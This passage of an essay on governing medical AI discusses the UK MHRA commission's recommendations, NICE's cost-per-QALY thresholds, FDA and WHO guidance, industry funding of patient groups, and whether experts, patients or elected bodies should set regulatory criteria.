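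The commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026. Among other things, it wants the MHRA to let new AI models into use in stages, under close supervision at first, and to monitor them for as long as hospitals use them. It also wants the public to be able to look up safety information about each device, and the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers, including fines, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

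The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that more than 12,000 people gave evidence to the commission. The commission also drew on workshops in which 78 members of the public discussed regulation in depth. They made accuracy their top priority, considered human oversight essential, and held that AI should not lead to worse care for any group. But a regulator that prioritises accuracy must still choose which errors to reduce. The rule against worse care is more definite and could become part of a minimum standard.

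The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026), but this didn't change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the MHRA plans to publish draft guidance on change control plans, similar to the FDA's, by December 2026, and a detailed timetable by spring 2027. A board with members from regulators, health bodies, research organisations and the governments of the UK's nations will oversee the work, but Burges Salmon's description of it doesn't mention patient groups. So patients have advised on the general direction, but officials will decide most of the details.

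A health bill now before Parliament would allow "ambulatory references to external standards", according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). A law with such a reference always refers to the latest version of a standard. If a standards committee revised a test for AI devices, the revision could take effect without anyone amending the law. This would help regulators keep up with software, but it would also give the committee power to change a legal requirement.

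The MHRA has two aims that can conflict. *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* reports that when the commission launched, the MHRA's chief executive promised that the agency would act on the recommendations to support the health service and help make the UK a "global hub for health tech investment". Faster approval may serve both patients and investors, but a regulator whose government also judges it by investment has a reason to avoid criteria that companies dislike.

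### Value for money and a trade deal

A device that the MHRA allows on the market may still be a poor use of the health service's money. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether a device is worth paying for. The MHRA's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* list NICE's evaluations among the existing safeguards for AI. NICE also publishes a framework describing the evidence that digital products, including AI, should have.

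NICE often measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts for less. In NICE's usual method, patients describe their own health, but the value of each state of health comes from surveys of the general public. Someone who has lived with an illness for ten years may rate it as less bad than a healthy person imagines, so the choice of whom to ask affects the result.

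For many years NICE generally recommended medicines that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise this range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a deal with the United States on medicines and tariffs. There may be good reasons for a higher limit, but it is odd to decide what a year of health is worth in a trade negotiation. The new limit could lead the health service to spend more on medicines and less on other care.

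NICE gives lay people more power than the other bodies described here. Its committees include lay members who help make decisions, though experts outnumber them. Patients who speak to a committee about their illness advise it but don't help make the decisions.

### The United States and the WHO

American law requires a reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective. Most AI devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to one already being sold. The law leaves open how hospitals or companies should measure an AI device's performance in everyday use. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public which measures to use, where the data should come from, what changes should trigger a response, and how people's use of a device affects its results. Anyone, including patients, could reply, but the request set no requirements and the replies don't bind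 the FDA.

In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, then versions available without a prescription or for children. The committee discussed the benefits, the risks and the evidence a company should provide, but the FDA does not have to follow its advice.

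Private bodies have written more general rules. The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) contains six commitments, including to ensure equity, involve the people affected and monitor performance. The commitments are deliberately general, and the Academy expects industries and organisations to write the detailed guides. Under the code, developers should put the commitments ahead of commercial interests "while still meeting business needs", but it doesn't explain what a company should do when it can't do both.

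The Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include hospitals and technology firms, tried to agree on more detailed guidance. *Building Consensus for Responsible AI in Healthcare* (Elmore, Mello and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 60 experts, including patient advocates, worked on it for a year. When they could not all agree, the chairs made the final recommendation. Contributors were unpaid, and one person declined to take part for that reason and for lack of time. Relying on unpaid work can skew a committee's membership towards people whose employers pay them while they volunteer. Several authors also disclose ties to industry, and one works for the health technology company Verily.

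The WHO's guidance applies to more countries than any other, but it isn't binding. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) sets out six principles, including protecting autonomy, promoting safety and ensuring equity. In 2024 the WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. It recommends that governments require independent audits after release, with results reported separately for groups such as older or disabled people. It also recommends that developers involve patients from the early stages of design. Governments still have to choose the measures and thresholds, and the WHO can't require developers to give patients a vote.

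### Patient groups and their funders

If patients had more authority, patient groups would probably exercise some of it for them, and many of these groups take money from industry. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy et al., 2017) examined 104 American groups with yearly revenues of at least $7.5 million. At least 83% had received money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39% had a current or former industry executive on their board. These figures may not hold for smaller groups, and they don't show whether the money changed what the groups asked for.

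Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows why people worry about who can set and change the criteria. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two trials in 2019 because early results suggested they would fail. A later analysis found that patients on a high dose declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the more favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

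The Alzheimer's Association, the largest American charity for people with the disease, campaigned for approval of Biogen's drug aducanumab. It had received money from Biogen, though it said drug companies provided only a small share of its income. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency considered this reduction reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Three of the agency's advisers resigned. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

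Biogen's money may not fully explain the charity's support. People with a fatal disease may want an uncertain drug without anyone paying them to say so, and the charity publicly criticised Biogen's price of $56,000 a year. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that had attacked the HIV trials, opposed approval. The larger problem was that the campaign appealed to patients' wishes on the question of whether aducanumab slowed their decline. Patients could say how much risk they would accept for that benefit, but not whether the drug provided it.

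The FDA had already used patients' views in a way that kept these questions apart. For *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (2015), Ho and colleagues surveyed 540 American adults with obesity. Participants chose between imaginary weight-loss devices that differed in how much weight people lost, how long the effect lasted and how dangerous they were. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much weight loss would make up for a given risk. For example, a relatively risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death to lose about 10% of their body weight for five years.

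In January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that blocks nerve signals between the brain and the stomach. The target was for treated patients to lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, but the difference after a year was 8.5 points. The FDA acknowledged the shortfall and explained that it had also considered a survey in which some patients said they would accept the device's risks for the weight loss it offered.

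The FDA decided that a benefit smaller than the 10-point target was enough for some patients, who could still refuse the implant. The trial remained a failure, and someone who distrusts revision could object that the FDA had found a way to pass the device anyway. But the target was itself a judgement about how much weight loss made the operation worthwhile, and the survey asked people who might have the operation. The FDA had sponsored the survey, so the manufacturer did not control the questions.

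The survey had limits as evidence for the decision. That some patients would accept a risk doesn't mean most would. The researchers chose which features participants could compare, and the FDA kept the final decision. Still, the method could help with AI. A screening programme could ask women how many false alarms they would accept for each extra cancer found, and a trial could measure how many of each an AI program produces.

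Industry funding is a good reason to be careful with patient groups, but financial ties count at least as much against other candidates for setting the criteria. A charity that gets part of its income from companies has a weaker tie to them than a standards delegate whose whole salary comes from one, and a developer that writes its own criteria has the strongest tie. A standard-setter that excluded patient groups because of their funding, while letting developers vote, would make capture by industry more likely. It could instead require everyone with a financial interest to disclose it, and let them give evidence but not vote.

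### The argument from expertise

One argument for giving experts authority over the criteria is that patients do better under rules written by people who understand the evidence. Most patients don't have the knowledge needed to set criteria. A lay panel might choose a test that sounds strict but is easy to pass, or a proxy that doesn't track anything patients care about. The FDA's advisers saw weaknesses in the evidence for aducanumab that many families could not be expected to see, and patients suffer when a health service relies on a treatment that doesn't work.

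The argument is convincing for questions of fact, but people can't learn from medicine or statistics how to weigh one harm against another. Expertise in those fields gave MASAI's researchers no special insight into whether their 20% safety margin was fair.

Deferring to people who may have thought harder about such trade-offs, including specialists in ethics, would still require someone to decide which of them to trust, because they disagree with one another. The philosopher David Estlund raised a deeper objection to deferring to experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He argued that a person can know better than others what they should do without having the right to tell them to do it. For example, a patient has the right to refuse a biopsy even if the doctor is correct that they should have one.

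### The argument from democratic legitimacy

The opposing view is that people who have to live with a rule should have some control over it, even if experts would have chosen a slightly better one. They are the ones harmed if the rule is bad. If they can also remove the rule-makers, the rule-makers have a reason to listen to them.

The argument for letting a majority set the criteria doesn't hold when the dispute is about facts, because a majority can't make an ineffective drug work. A majority may also choose criteria that neglect a minority.

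It is also unclear who should vote. A breast-screening program affects the women it screens, taxpayers, and other patients who need the same radiologists. European rules also affect people outside Europe. Benin relied mainly on them for its medical devices, although its citizens cannot vote for the European Parliament.

Giving power to a patient group doesn't make a decision democratic, since the public didn't elect the group. A minister has a better claim to speak for the public, but few people vote based on a government's policy on mammography software. The more often an elected body delegates a decision, as the EU does with harmonised standards, the harder it is for voters to hold anyone responsible for the result.

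### Choosing an authority for one decision

People are more likely to agree about who should make a particular decision than about who should govern medical AI in general. In breast screening, for example, whether interval cancers are a good proxy for deaths is a factual question, so researchers with long-term records should answer it. Their claim to authority would be stronger if their earlier predictions about proxies had mostly come true, which others can check. A patient group that disagreed would need better data rather than more members.

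The safety margin for a trial like MASAI is partly a matter of values. Before the trial, the organisers could explain to a representative sample of women what different margins would mean, and ask which they would accept. If nearly all accepted a 20% margin, it would hardly matter whether researchers or patients had the final say. If most accepted only 10%, the researchers would have to explain why their view should prevail.

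They might have an explanation, because radiologists who read fewer mammograms can read other patients' scans sooner. Women invited for screening have no more right than radiologists to decide how long those patients wait. A public body responsible for both the women and the other patients has a better claim to choose the margin, provided it uses the survey, publishes its reasons and hears appeals, as accountability for reasonableness requires.

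A legislature or court should set the largest acceptable gap between ethnic groups as part of a minimum standard. A survey of all women would be a poor guide to that limit, because most respondents would not belong to the group that is worse off. The legislature or court would need experts to tell it how small a gap a trial can detect, and people from the affected groups to explain how the errors harm them.

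A standard-setter can also test for capture by having committee members record their preferred margin before they discuss it, then publishing the answers with each member's financial ties. If members with ties to developers regularly preferred looser margins than members without ties who had seen the same evidence, that would be a good reason to take away their vote. A committee of 12 would have to make many decisions before anyone could distinguish a pattern from chance.

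Some disputes will remain, because people disagree about whether a question is factual. The liver score's designers could regard the five-year limit as technical, since they had only five years of data, but young patients saw it as a decision about whose years counted. An organisation that treats a choice as technical has little reason to consult anyone, so others should also be able to reopen it.

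Patient groups could have the right to force a review but not to decide its result. In 2015, that right would have required the transplant service to defend the five-year limit in public before the scheme began.
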